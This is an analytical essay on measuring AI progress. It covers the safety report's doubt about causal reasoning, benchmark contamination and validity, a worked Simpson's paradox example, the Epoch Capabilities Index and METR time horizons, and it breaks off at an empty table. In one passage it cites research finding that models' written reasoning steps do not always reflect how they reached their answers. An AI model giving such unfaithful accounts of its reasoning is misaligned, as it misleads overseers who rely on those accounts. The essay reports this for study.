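# Measuring the pace of AI capability progress, and whether causal reasoning has advanced

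## The claim of rapid progress and the doubt about causal reasoning

General-purpose AI means systems that can do many kinds of task, unlike a program that only plays chess or only reads X-rays. The best-known examples are large language models such as GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Since about 2020, their scores on tests of mathematics, programming, science and general knowledge have kept rising. Researchers broadly agree on this, but they disagree about what the scores measure. One disputed ability is causal reasoning, which means working out what would happen if somebody changed something, rather than noticing which things usually occur together.

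The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) stated in May 2024 that general-purpose AI was progressing rapidly "according to many metrics". Two paragraphs later, it added that researchers debated whether scaling, the practice of training ever larger models, had brought "progress on fundamental challenges such as causal reasoning". Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired the report, and its 75 contributors included nominees of 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations.

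In the slightly different version on the UK government's web page for the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, the debate is about whether there has been significant progress at all. This is a different question, because models could get better at causal reasoning for some reason other than their size. The answer would then be "no" in the first version and "yes" in the web page's version.

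### The two positions

Bengio's interim report puts the growth in computation for training leading models at about fourfold a year and the growth in training data at 2.5-fold, while algorithms became 1.5 to 3 times more efficient each year. Performance on broad measures improved regularly with these inputs, and researchers could estimate beforehand how much more accurately models would predict the next word of a text when given more computation and data.

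Some researchers read this record as real progress in understanding and reasoning. They think that much more computation, perhaps with moderate new ideas, could produce systems that work at a broadly human level on most cognitive tasks. Sceptics think that deep learning, the training of many-layered artificial neural networks on which all these systems depend, lacks components of intelligence that no amount of scaling will add. They list causal reasoning, abstraction from a few examples, common sense, and flexible world models. A world model is an internal picture of how things work that lets a system predict the result of an action it has never seen anyone take, so it is closely related to causal reasoning. If the sceptics are right, human-level systems need conceptual breakthroughs, which are rare and hard to predict.

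The sources behind the sceptical position are older and thinner than its prominence suggests. For the claim about causal reasoning the interim report has a single citation, *The Book of Why* by the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the science writer Dana Mackenzie, in an edition of 2019. That book predates GPT-4 and its contemporaries by years. It gives a reason to expect a limit, but it cannot contain a measurement of whether those models run into it. For the other missing components the citations are a 2018 address by Yann LeCun, *The Power and Limits of Deep Learning*, and three works by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. Only one of the three, a 2023 comparison of people with GPT-4 that she wrote with Palmarini and Moskvichev, is an experiment on a model of that generation, and it tested abstraction. (They presented it at a workshop named after the charge that language models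 are "causal parrots", which repeat causal statements they have met in text.)

The optimists' side is no better supported on this point. The interim report cites only one paper for it, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), a position paper with Bengio himself as first author. So as the report presents them, neither side relies on a test of causal reasoning in a large language model.

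The contributors reasonably thought that the two views might be compatible, since a system can reason worse than most people and still improve with each generation. The main question is whether that gap shrinks as overall performance improves. The regularity of scaling is of limited help in answering this because it holds for averages, and the contributors wrote that nobody could reliably predict far in advance when a specific ability would appear. A combined measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges results from many benchmarks into one number, has the same weakness, since it can rise while one particular ability does not improve.

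### What became of the clause

The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), came out in January 2025. It does not mention causal reasoning in its key findings or in the part of the executive summary on capabilities, where the topic had appeared eight months earlier. The limits given there are practical ones, unreliability at acting in the physical world and at long tasks on computers. Experts still disagreed about whether scaling would remove them. In a late note, Bengio added that o3, a new OpenAI model, had achieved a breakthrough on a key test of abstract reasoning that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach. Abstraction had been on the sceptics' list, so at least one of their doubts had begun to look weaker.

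The First Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), published in October 2025, does not discuss causal reasoning. It instead describes a broader debate over whether recent gains reflect "genuine reasoning ability", and it attributes many of the biggest gains to training methods applied after the main training run and to more computation when answering. This makes the 2024 question about scaling partly out of date, at least where scaling means building bigger models. The executive summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) opens with a different contrast, between rapid gains in AI capabilities and the slow emergence of evidence on AI risks.

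The clause about causal reasoning thus lost its prominent place after the interim report. The passages that replaced it cover wider questions, and none contains a finding that models had learned to reason about causes, so the change is not evidence that they had.

### What a score can and cannot tell

Most of the evidence for rapid progress comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. For one benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, experts wrote more than 2,500 very hard questions in over 100 subjects. According to Bengio and colleagues, models from early 2024 answered fewer than 5% of them correctly, and the best models of August 2025 answered about 26% correctly.

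A benchmark score records what a model did on one test under one set-up, whereas a capability is what the model can do across situations. Researchers can't observe a capability directly, so they infer it from behaviour in particular contexts, as Bengio's interim report explains. The inference can overestimate or underestimate the capability. On MATH, a benchmark of mathematical problems, an early evaluation gave GPT-4 a score of 42.5%. Later work with GPT-4 reached 84.3% by adding a tool that ran computer code and a routine for checking answers. The score nearly doubled because of changes to the harness, the software around the model that sets its prompts, tools and number of attempts. Treating 42.5% as the limit of GPT-4's mathematical ability would have badly underestimated it.

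As scores rise, a benchmark eventually becomes saturated, meaning that the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, was approaching saturation in 2025. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports that the leading models scored about 75% in December 2024 and 85% less than a year later. That ten-point gain is hard to compare with a ten-point gain on a test where the best model starts at 5%. Comparing scores with a human baseline does not always help either. The baseline for ImageNet, an image recognition dataset, came from a single graduate student.

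A score can also rise because of contamination, which means that the test's questions, answers or close copies of them were in the model's training data. Outsiders have trouble ruling this out because developers train on a large part of the internet and often do not publish what they used. The October 2025 update cites an analysis of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. The analysis found up to 35% word-for-word overlap between models' output and the benchmark's problems, compared with 18% for similar tasks from other coding benchmarks. Some overlap would occur even without contamination, so the comparison matters more than the 35% alone.

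Even a clean benchmark may measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after, which is separate from whether the result would repeat on a second run or carry over to real work. The usual threat is a shortcut, a surface pattern that predicts the right answer without the reasoning the test should require. Suppose that in a set of questions about cause and effect, the cause nearly always comes first in the sentence. A model that picks the first-named event would score well without knowing anything about causes. A question such as "Does smoking cause lung cancer?" has a related defect, because a model can answer it by recalling causal knowledge that appears in countless texts. To test causal reasoning, a question has to require the model to work out an effect from a stated causal structure and some data.

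Many current models have a reasoning mode, in which they write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers create this mode largely through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for correct solutions. The steps raise scores on hard problems, but a reward for the right answer does not by itself require the steps to be valid. Bengio and colleagues also cite research in which the written steps did not always match the reasoning the model had actually used.

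### The ladder of causation

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which he calls the ladder of causation: association (seeing), intervention (doing) and counterfactual (imagining). In *The Book of Why*, he and Mackenzie place the learning machines of their day on the lowest level, association.

A hospital has 1,000 patients with the same disease, half severe and half mild. Doctors give a drug to 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones. Among the mild patients, 90% recover with the drug and 80% without it. Among the severe patients, 50% recover with the drug and 40% without it.

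| Group | With the drug | Recovered | Without the drug | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| Severe | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| All | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 360 (72%) |

One first-rung question is how likely a patient who took the drug is to recover. The bottom line gives the answer, 58%, against 72% for those who did not take it. These numbers are correct and useful to someone who only wants to predict. For example, an insurer who learns that a patient took the drug should expect a worse outcome.

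A doctor needs the second rung: what would happen if everyone got the drug? Pearl writes do(drug) for setting the treatment by intervention, to keep it apart from merely observing who was treated. The raw comparison misleads the doctor because severity is a confounder, a common cause of two variables. It makes treatment more likely and recovery less likely, so the treated group is full of people who were going to do badly anyway. The remedy is to take the recovery rate within each severity group and weight it by that group's share of all patients:

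P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

P(recovery | do(no drug)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60

Giving the drug to everyone raises recovery from 60% to 70%, although treated patients recover less often than untreated ones. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

The calculation assumes that severity comes before treatment and influences it, and that there is no other confounder. The table does not contain this information. The same numbers could arise if doctors assigned the drug by coin toss and "severe" described the patient's state a week later. In that case, the drug would raise the share of severe patients from 20% to 80%, and the overall recovery rates would show its true effect, a drop from 72% to 58%. A doctor who adjusted for severity would then recommend a harmful treatment. Data from more patients would make the percentages more precise but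 would not help to choose between the two explanations.

The third rung concerns a single case. In the original story, one severely ill patient took the drug and recovered. Would this patient have recovered without it? Neither the table nor a perfect experiment can settle this, because both show only that 50% of severe patients recover with the drug and 40% without it. Those figures fit a case where 40% recover either way, 10% recover only with the drug, and 50% never do. Then 80% of those who recover on the drug would have recovered anyway. The figures also fit a case where 50% recover only with the drug, 40% recover only without it because the drug harms them, and 10% never do. Then this patient would definitely not have recovered without the drug. The probability that the patient would have recovered anyway is 80% if we assume that the drug never harms anybody. Without some such assumption,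 it could be anywhere from 0 to 80%.

Sceptics expect a ceiling because a system that learns only from records of which things occur together cannot derive the ladder's upper rungs from them, however many records it has. The argument is sound for such a system, but it is less clear whether it applies to a language model. The training text includes what people write about experiments, mechanisms and regrets as well as correlations. A user can also state the causal structure in the question, as the two hospital stories do. A model could in principle compute with that structure, or it could reproduce the sort of answer that usually follows such a story. We cannot tell from the ladder alone which of these a model does.

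### Three senses of "genuine" progress

People who ask whether models have progressed on causal reasoning may be asking about reliability (whether models give the right answer more often), procedure (whether they reach it by a valid causal method, such as the weighting above), or transfer (whether their answers stay right on unfamiliar problems). The hospital example shows that evidence for one of these is not necessarily evidence for the others.

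A model can be reliable on familiar problems without being able to transfer what it learned to new ones. In the usual textbook example of Simpson's paradox, the treatment that looks worse turns out to be better. A model trained on many such passages might answer "the drug helps" every time and get full marks on a hundred variations, but it would recommend the harmful drug in the coin-toss story. The evidence for this kind of fragility comes from tests of general reasoning, not causal reasoning. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which the performance of reasoning models fell by as much as 65% when the questions were rephrased. That is the largest drop, so it indicates how severe the problem can be but not how common it is. Larger models do not always do better. Bengio's interim report describes tests that asked models to complete a familiar phrase with a new ending, and larger models more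 often reproduced the memorised ending instead. On some of these tests, performance may improve again in even larger models.

A correct answer is weak evidence of a valid method, since the October 2025 update mentions models that reached correct answers through flawed logic. A model could also use a valid method and still get the wrong answer. For example, it could set up the weighting correctly but make a multiplication error and report 65%, which the benchmark would mark wrong. If its arithmetic then improved, its score on "causal reasoning" would rise with no change in how it handles causes. This is a practical worry because mathematics is among the fields where models improved most in 2025.

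Whether success on new problems shows that a model has a valid procedure depends largely on how the problems are new. The rule "always compare within the groups" gives the right answer for drugs, fertilisers and school programmes, including ones the model has never seen, provided that the grouping variable is a confounder. But the rule is a shortcut that fails when the treatment changes the grouping variable, as in the coin-toss story, and can also fail when that variable is a collider, something that two other variables both cause. For example, among people admitted to a hospital for either of two unrelated illnesses, those without the first must have the second, so comparing only admitted patients makes the illnesses look connected. A test that changes the topic but keeps the causal structure would not detect the shortcut. An examiner also cannot rely on the steps a model writes to identify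 its method if those steps may differ from what produced the answer. A pair of problems with identical numbers but different causal structures is more informative than either problem alone, because any method that uses only the numbers must get one of them wrong.

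## The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI trends, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index is designed to compare models tested on different benchmarks, over periods longer than any one benchmark takes to saturate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Three of the paper's five authors work at Epoch AI and two at Google DeepMind, which funded the work.

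### How the index works

Examiners face the same problem when pupils sit different papers. If enough pupils take two of the papers, their results show how much harder one is than the other, and the examiners can then compare pupils who never sat the same one. Ho and colleagues do this with models and benchmarks. They give every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and they assume that

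score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped (sigmoid) curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through 0.5 at x = 0. A model therefore scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. A benchmark's slope is steep when its questions are about equally hard, because a slightly better model can answer many more of them, and shallower when the benchmark mixes easy questions with very hard ones.

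Psychologists use almost the same formula, called item response theory, to score exams. They apply it to single questions, but Ho and colleagues apply it to a benchmark's average score because question-level results are often unavailable. As a result, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves and entering both would double its weight.

The data consist of 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible scores. Because the method depends on different models having scores on the same benchmarks, Ho and colleagues left out any model with three scores or fewer. Epoch ran some of the tests itself, always with the same set-up. The other scores come from outside sources, which often used a different harness for each model. A least-squares routine searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted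 and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. The routine doesn't use release dates or training computation, so the formula doesn't force the trend to rise.

The benchmark scores don't determine the scale's origin or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves each difference C − D unchanged. Doubling all capabilities and difficulties while halving all slopes leaves each product α(C − D) unchanged. Neither change affects the predicted scores, so researchers have to choose an origin and a unit. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On the public scale, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two models are 0.84 units apart in the paper, so one of the paper's units equals about 24 public points.

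### Why a single benchmark loses sight of progress

Ho and colleagues estimate a capability of 1.60 for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, and 2.65 for GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting. On three imaginary benchmarks with a slope of 2, the formula predicts these scores:

| Difficulty of the benchmark | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 99.5% | 3 points |
| 2 | 31% | 79% | 48 points |
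| 4 | 1% | 6% | 5 points |

The difference in capability is 1.05 units in every row, but only the middle benchmark shows the size of the change. Someone with only the easy benchmark would conclude that progress had almost stopped, and someone with only the hard one would conclude that neither model could do much.

The calculation also works backwards, from scores to capability. The natural logarithm of the odds of success is −0.8 for a score of 31% and 1.3 for a score of 79%. Dividing the difference of 2.1 by the slope gives back the 1.05 units. But this method is unreliable on a nearly saturated benchmark. Suppose that GPT-5 scored 98% on the easy benchmark instead of 99.5% because a few answer keys were wrong. Taken alone, that score would imply a capability of 1.95, so a drop of 1.5 percentage points would lower the estimate by more than a year of progress at the usual rate. The least-squares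 fit reduces this error because a large change in capability barely alters the predicted score at the flat ends of the curve. A model's estimated capability therefore depends mainly on benchmarks where it scores in the middle range.

### The trend up to 2026

According to Ho and colleagues, the capability of the best available model rose by 0.55 units a year from 2023 to late 2025 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 public points. Using models released up to the summer of 2026, Epoch AI later put the rate at 14 points a year for reasoning models, counted from the first of them in September 2024, and at 6 points a year for models without a reasoning mode. Each model in this selection from Epoch's table set a record for its kind:

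| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1 to 128.9 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | set by definition |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3 to 155.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1 to 161.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

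The intervals matter most near the top. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both from July 2026, score 161.6 and 161.1, well inside the interval for Claude Fable 5, so the index can't rank the three. *FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to 12 AI agents working on 48 computer science research tasks, and its intervals also separated only agents whose scores were far apart. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, reported in November 2026 that two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, matched on the index, but he didn't give the score.

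Points on the index mean little without a comparison to a real test. In an earlier edition of Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 nano has an index value of 138.8 and solves 8% of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematical problems. GPT-5 mini, at its medium setting, has a value of 142.0 and solves 19%. In this part of the scale, a difference of about three points corresponds to more than double the FrontierMath score.

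The index can also be used to estimate roughly how much of the rise came from scaling. Ho and colleagues looked at three families of Llama models from Meta, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. Within a family, ten times more computation added about 0.39 units of capability. They then estimated that better algorithms and data improved the best models by about 0.3 units a year at constant computation. On this central estimate, better methods account for more than half of the yearly rise of 0.55 units. For scaling to supply the remaining 0.25 units, training computation would have to grow about 4.5-fold a year, which is close to the fourfold growth reported in the interim safety report of 2024. The split is uncertain, because the estimated contribution of better methods ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year depending on which Llama family is used.

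### The claimed acceleration of 2024

The best-known finding from the index appears in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*: after April 2024, the top score grew about 90% faster than before. To detect such a break, Epoch's analysts first kept only the records, meaning models that scored higher than every earlier one. There were 17 between December 2021 and December 2025. The analysts then fitted two straight lines that have to meet at a date τ:

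ECI = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ)

The slope is b before τ and b + c after it. Of 5,000 possible dates for τ, 8 April 2024 gave the smallest squared errors. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 after it. The ratio is 1.85, an increase of 85%, so "90%" is rounded up slightly.

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the improvement has to be big enough to justify the extra parameters. Epoch used two standard criteria that penalise each parameter, and they favoured two lines by 13.5 to 1 and 5.7 to 1. Epoch also resampled the data at random many times and repeated the fit. In 90% of the repetitions, the speed-up factor lay between 1.3 and 3.1 and the break between March 2023 and August 2024. A speed-up therefore looks more likely than none, but its size is very uncertain.

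The evidence also rests on few models. In the table Epoch published with the analysis, only six of the 17 records come before the break. Four of them appeared within about three months, between December 2021 and March 2022, and some of their scores are very uncertain (for Gopher, a DeepMind model, the interval runs from 82 to 110). The other two are GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Searching through thousands of possible break dates is also more likely to improve the fit by chance than adding an ordinary parameter is.

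Ho and colleagues tested a similar detector on simulated data in which progress never accelerated, and it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. On the real scores, it found a break in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. The increase was by a factor of 1.95, just under the threshold of 2 they had set for a detection. They recommend using the detector to flag cases for investigation, in combination with other evidence.

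Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides some of that other evidence. It compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, on four measures: the ECI, an index of mathematics benchmarks, an index based on a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. METR is an organisation that tests AI systems, and its time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long humans take, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Epoch AI's analysts fitted each curve to the results of earlier models and checked how well it predicted the results of models from the next six months.

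On three of the four measures, a pair of lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves also fit well, so the analysts could not settle on a growth rate. On WeirdML, a single straight line fit best, but there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysts could easily have missed a break.

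I would not count the three positive results as three independent confirmations.

All three measures draw mainly on mathematics and programming, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. If laboratories shifted their training towards these tasks in 2024, all three would have risen together, whatever happened to other abilities. Epoch's analysts warn that the speed-up may be smaller where answers are harder to check.

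The link between the break and reasoning models is also less clear than it looks. The first reasoning model came out in September 2024, five months after the estimated break and outside the interval for its date. Part of this mismatch may come from the method, which fits two lines that have to meet. If reasoning models brought a sudden jump of three points and then growth that was seven points a year faster, the lines would meet about five months before the jump. But in Epoch AI's later table, the best score among models without a reasoning mode rose only 0.3 points between March 2023 and February 2024, and then 11 points in the following year. Progress in these models therefore seems to have sped up as well, unless GPT-4's score is too high and hides earlier growth, which its wide interval allows.

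The measured trend also depends on which models are included. In November 2026 METR assessed whether AI research at Anthropic had accelerated, partly by using Anthropic's own version of the index. According to a summary by Globaia, METR's figure for the trend was higher than the one Anthropic had published, mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models.

### Faster on which scale?

Whether progress has sped up depends partly on what one plots. Ho and colleagues found that capability predicts METR's time horizon fairly well (R² = 0.85) through the formula

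time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

This gives time horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. A steady gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the time horizon by 7.6 every year, so linear growth in capability produces exponential growth in the time horizon.

Epoch AI describes the index as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The formula does not justify this. Replace every capability by A = e^C and every difficulty by B = e^D, and it becomes

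score = A^α / (A^α + B^α)

The new version predicts exactly the same score for every model on every benchmark, so no benchmark result could show which scale is right. On the new scale, GPT-4 is at 5 and GPT-5 is at 14, and steady progress of 0.55 units a year becomes growth of 73% a year. In a comment on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a reader argued that if progress is linear, the index is more likely to be linear than the logarithm of the time horizon, because it draws on more, and more varied, data. That is a good reason to trust the index's estimates more, but we can't use the extra data to choose between C and e^C.

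The logistic formula gives a unit of C a precise meaning in terms of odds. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, the rates of growth in C that Ho and colleagues found imply that the odds of a correct answer doubled every year until the break in April 2024 and quadrupled every year afterwards. This claim can be tested without judging how impressive ten points are.

A sharp break would remain under any smooth change of scale, because rescaling multiplies the slopes just before and just after the break by the same factor, leaving their ratio at 1.85. Gradual acceleration can disappear, because a curve that bends upwards on one scale can be straight on another. Epoch's analysts could not clearly tell a break from a smooth curve, so the acceleration they measured may depend on the choice of scale.

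People's impressions aren't conclusive either. In a fit that includes older models, Ho and colleagues estimate a gain of about 0.6 units from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about 1.0 from GPT-4 to GPT-5, although many people found the second gain less impressive. They suggest that the many notable releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 may have made the improvement less noticeable, but caution that the estimates for the oldest models are unreliable.

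The S-shaped curve was chosen partly for convenience. When Ho and colleagues replaced it with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the fit was about as good (R² of 0.868 against 0.864). Zvi Mowshowitz argues that scores on a fixed benchmark follow an S-curve because people typically compose benchmarks with little spread between the easy and the hard questions. A benchmark whose questions kept getting harder could produce a different curve.

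A scale can rank models reliably and still be unreliable about how far apart they are, and growth rates depend on those distances. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a scale with a formula similar to Epoch's from 4,605 scores for 782 models, to measure how fast the price of AI services fell at constant quality. Ten benchmarks linked the older models to the newer ones, and six of them behaved differently for different generations of models, as they would if contaminated. When Zhu removed the six, the ranking of the models hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.998). But the part of the price decline that came from rising capability shrank to about half its size under two of three statistical treatments, and the third showed a smaller, uncertain change. Epoch's index uses other data and another fitting procedure, so the halving may not apply to it.

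Ho and colleagues put their own trend through a less demanding test. They repeated the analysis 100 times, dropping benchmarks at random each time, and the yearly gain stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units in 95% of cases. This suggests that the trend doesn't depend heavily on any single benchmark. The test is less informative about a defect that many benchmarks share, because a random selection keeps roughly the same mix of sound and defective ones.

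### Whether one number is enough

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe what a model can do. They chose the simplest version to see whether it would work at all, and for most purposes it did. The formula explains an average of 81% of the variation for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% for those with more than 25.

Some of the remaining errors correlate with which laboratory made the model. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 does better than its general capability predicts and Gemini 2.0 Flash does worse. On GeoBench, which tests work with images, Gemini models do better than predicted and several Claude models do worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises its models more for programming and Google DeepMind more for work with images.

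Greg Burnham found the same pattern in a 2025 essay for Epoch, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. He applied principal component analysis, which finds the dimensions along which data vary most, to nearly the same scores. Two dimensions accounted for most of the variation. The first corresponds roughly to the index. Burnham named the second "Claudiness" because it combines strong programming with weak vision and mathematics, a common profile among Claude models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) had earlier reported that a few dimensions explain much of the variation between language models. Within a family of models, scores on these dimensions rose steadily with the logarithm of training computation.

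A strong first dimension does not prove that models have a single general ability. Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size and vocabulary rise together because both depend on age, so one number could summarise both quite well. Newer AI models likewise tend to have more computation, more data and better training, which raise many scores at once. These are confounders, as in the hospital example. A set of models that differ greatly in age and size will therefore show a dominant dimension even if the underlying abilities are largely unrelated. The second dimension is small in this data, but it would matter a lot to someone choosing a model for programming.

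New benchmarks cause a different problem because most models score near zero on them, and such scores contain little information. For example, a score of 6% for GPT-5 fits a benchmark with a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 4, but also one with a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 5.35. Ho and colleagues think that their estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high for this reason. This should have a modest effect on the trend in capability, since low scores have little weight in the fit, but it could have a much larger effect on forecasts of when models will master a given benchmark.

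Developers might also train for particular benchmarks or publish only flattering results. Ho and colleagues checked this by comparing benchmarks on which at least one leading laboratory had reported a score with benchmarks on which none had. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the benchmarks with reported scores, or two to three months of progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large, so the result was not statistically significant. The comparison included only 19 benchmarks, so it can't rule out a moderate effect. Epoch AI mentions some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, optimise for benchmarks more aggressively.

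Ho and colleagues reply to critics of the single number that the method is flexible. Anyone who distrusts the choice of benchmarks can fit the formula to others or give some of them more weight. They also suggest a version with several dimensions as future work. Epoch has taken a step in this direction with separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

### Causal reasoning in the index

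None of the benchmarks that Ho and colleagues list is dedicated to causal reasoning. Many test mathematics, programming, science, common sense or computer use. Two older collections are partly causal. One of the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard is on causal judgement, and SuperGLUE includes a set of questions in which a model picks the more plausible cause or effect. But the index uses only the average score for each collection. A model that went from 50% to 100% on the causal task in BIG-Bench Hard would raise its average by about two points, on one of 38 benchmarks. PIQA and the Visual Physics Comprehension Test cover how physical objects behave, which is closer to the world models that sceptics say are missing, but neither tests whether a model can work out an effect from a stated causal structure and data.

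The rise of the index is therefore almost no evidence for or against progress in causal reasoning. The training that improved models at mathematics might also have improved them at questions with a stated causal structure, because a computer can often check the answers, like the recovery rates in the hospital example. The index contains too few of these questions to show whether it did.

Adding a good causal benchmark would be of limited help, because its slope would be fitted to the models' scores. If models improved very slowly on it, the slope would be low. With a slope of 0.3 and a difficulty of 2, for example, the predicted score would be 47% for GPT-4 and 55% for GPT-5, and this would still count as a good fit. A low slope also reduces a benchmark's influence on the capability estimates. If models made no progress on the causal benchmark, its slope would be close to zero, it would have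 almost no influence, and the index could keep rising by 14 points a year.

The slope itself would be informative, although a low one could also mean that the questions vary widely in difficulty. A separate causal index, modelled on the one for mathematics, would not solve the problem, because Epoch AI scales its specialised indices to the same level as the general one. A model with a general value of 155 and a mathematics value of 160 does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general value of 160. This shows which models are unusually good at mathematics for their general level, but if all models were equally far behind in causal reasoning, the rescaling would hide it.

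## METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is measured in human working time, whereas Epoch's index has an arbitrary unit.

### From human hours to a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks, nearly all from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The 66 shortest take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. One is to pick out the shell script from a list of four file names. Most of the longer tasks come from HCAST, a collection of tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours. In one, a person infers from examples the rules for converting data files from one format to another, then writes a program to do it, which takes 56 minutes. Seven machine-learning research problems from a set called RE-Bench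 are each set at eight hours.

Next, METR timed professionals, whom it calls baseliners, as they attempted the tasks. They had about five years' experience on average and made over 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded, and METR estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no usable timing. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times in a harness that gave it tools, and METR converted every result to a pass or a failure.

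For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted the curve

probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in Epoch's index. The fit gives each model a time horizon h and a slope β, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Epoch estimates a benchmark's difficulty from models' scores, while METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. Human time gives the time horizon its unit, but using it this way assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. The assumption held fairly well on the original tasks, where models' average success rate fell steadily with the logarithm of human time (R² of about 0.8). Because the time horizon is expressed in human time, it does not measure how long a model can work alone. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) points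 out that models are usually much faster than people on the tasks they solve.

### How slowly success falls

On the original tasks, METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Its 80% time horizon was only 27 minutes. The longer task is 10.7 times the length of the shorter one, or about 3.4 doublings. Between the two, the odds of success fall from 4 to 1 to even, so each doubling of the length multiplies the odds by about two thirds. This gives the following predictions:

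| Length of task | Odds of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 27 to 1 | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2.5 to 1 | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 20 hours | 0.4 to 1 | 30% |

According to the curve, the model should fail some one-minute tasks and still complete almost a third of the 20-hour ones.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord considered a simpler pattern, in which an agent might have a constant risk of failing for every minute a task takes a human, just as a radioactive atom has a constant risk of decaying. The 80% time horizon would then be about a third of the 50% one. For Claude Opus 4.5 that would be 93 minutes, more than three times METR's figure. The earlier models in the study by Kwa and colleagues had 80% time horizons four to six times shorter than their 50% ones,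 so success generally falls more slowly as tasks get longer than a constant risk implies.

A likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in how hard they are for a model. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page for new estimates, reports that GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate therefore doesn't mean that the model has a 50% chance of completing each task of that length.

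### The series and its doubling times

In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The table shows some of these results, followed by a later estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the interval for that model.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
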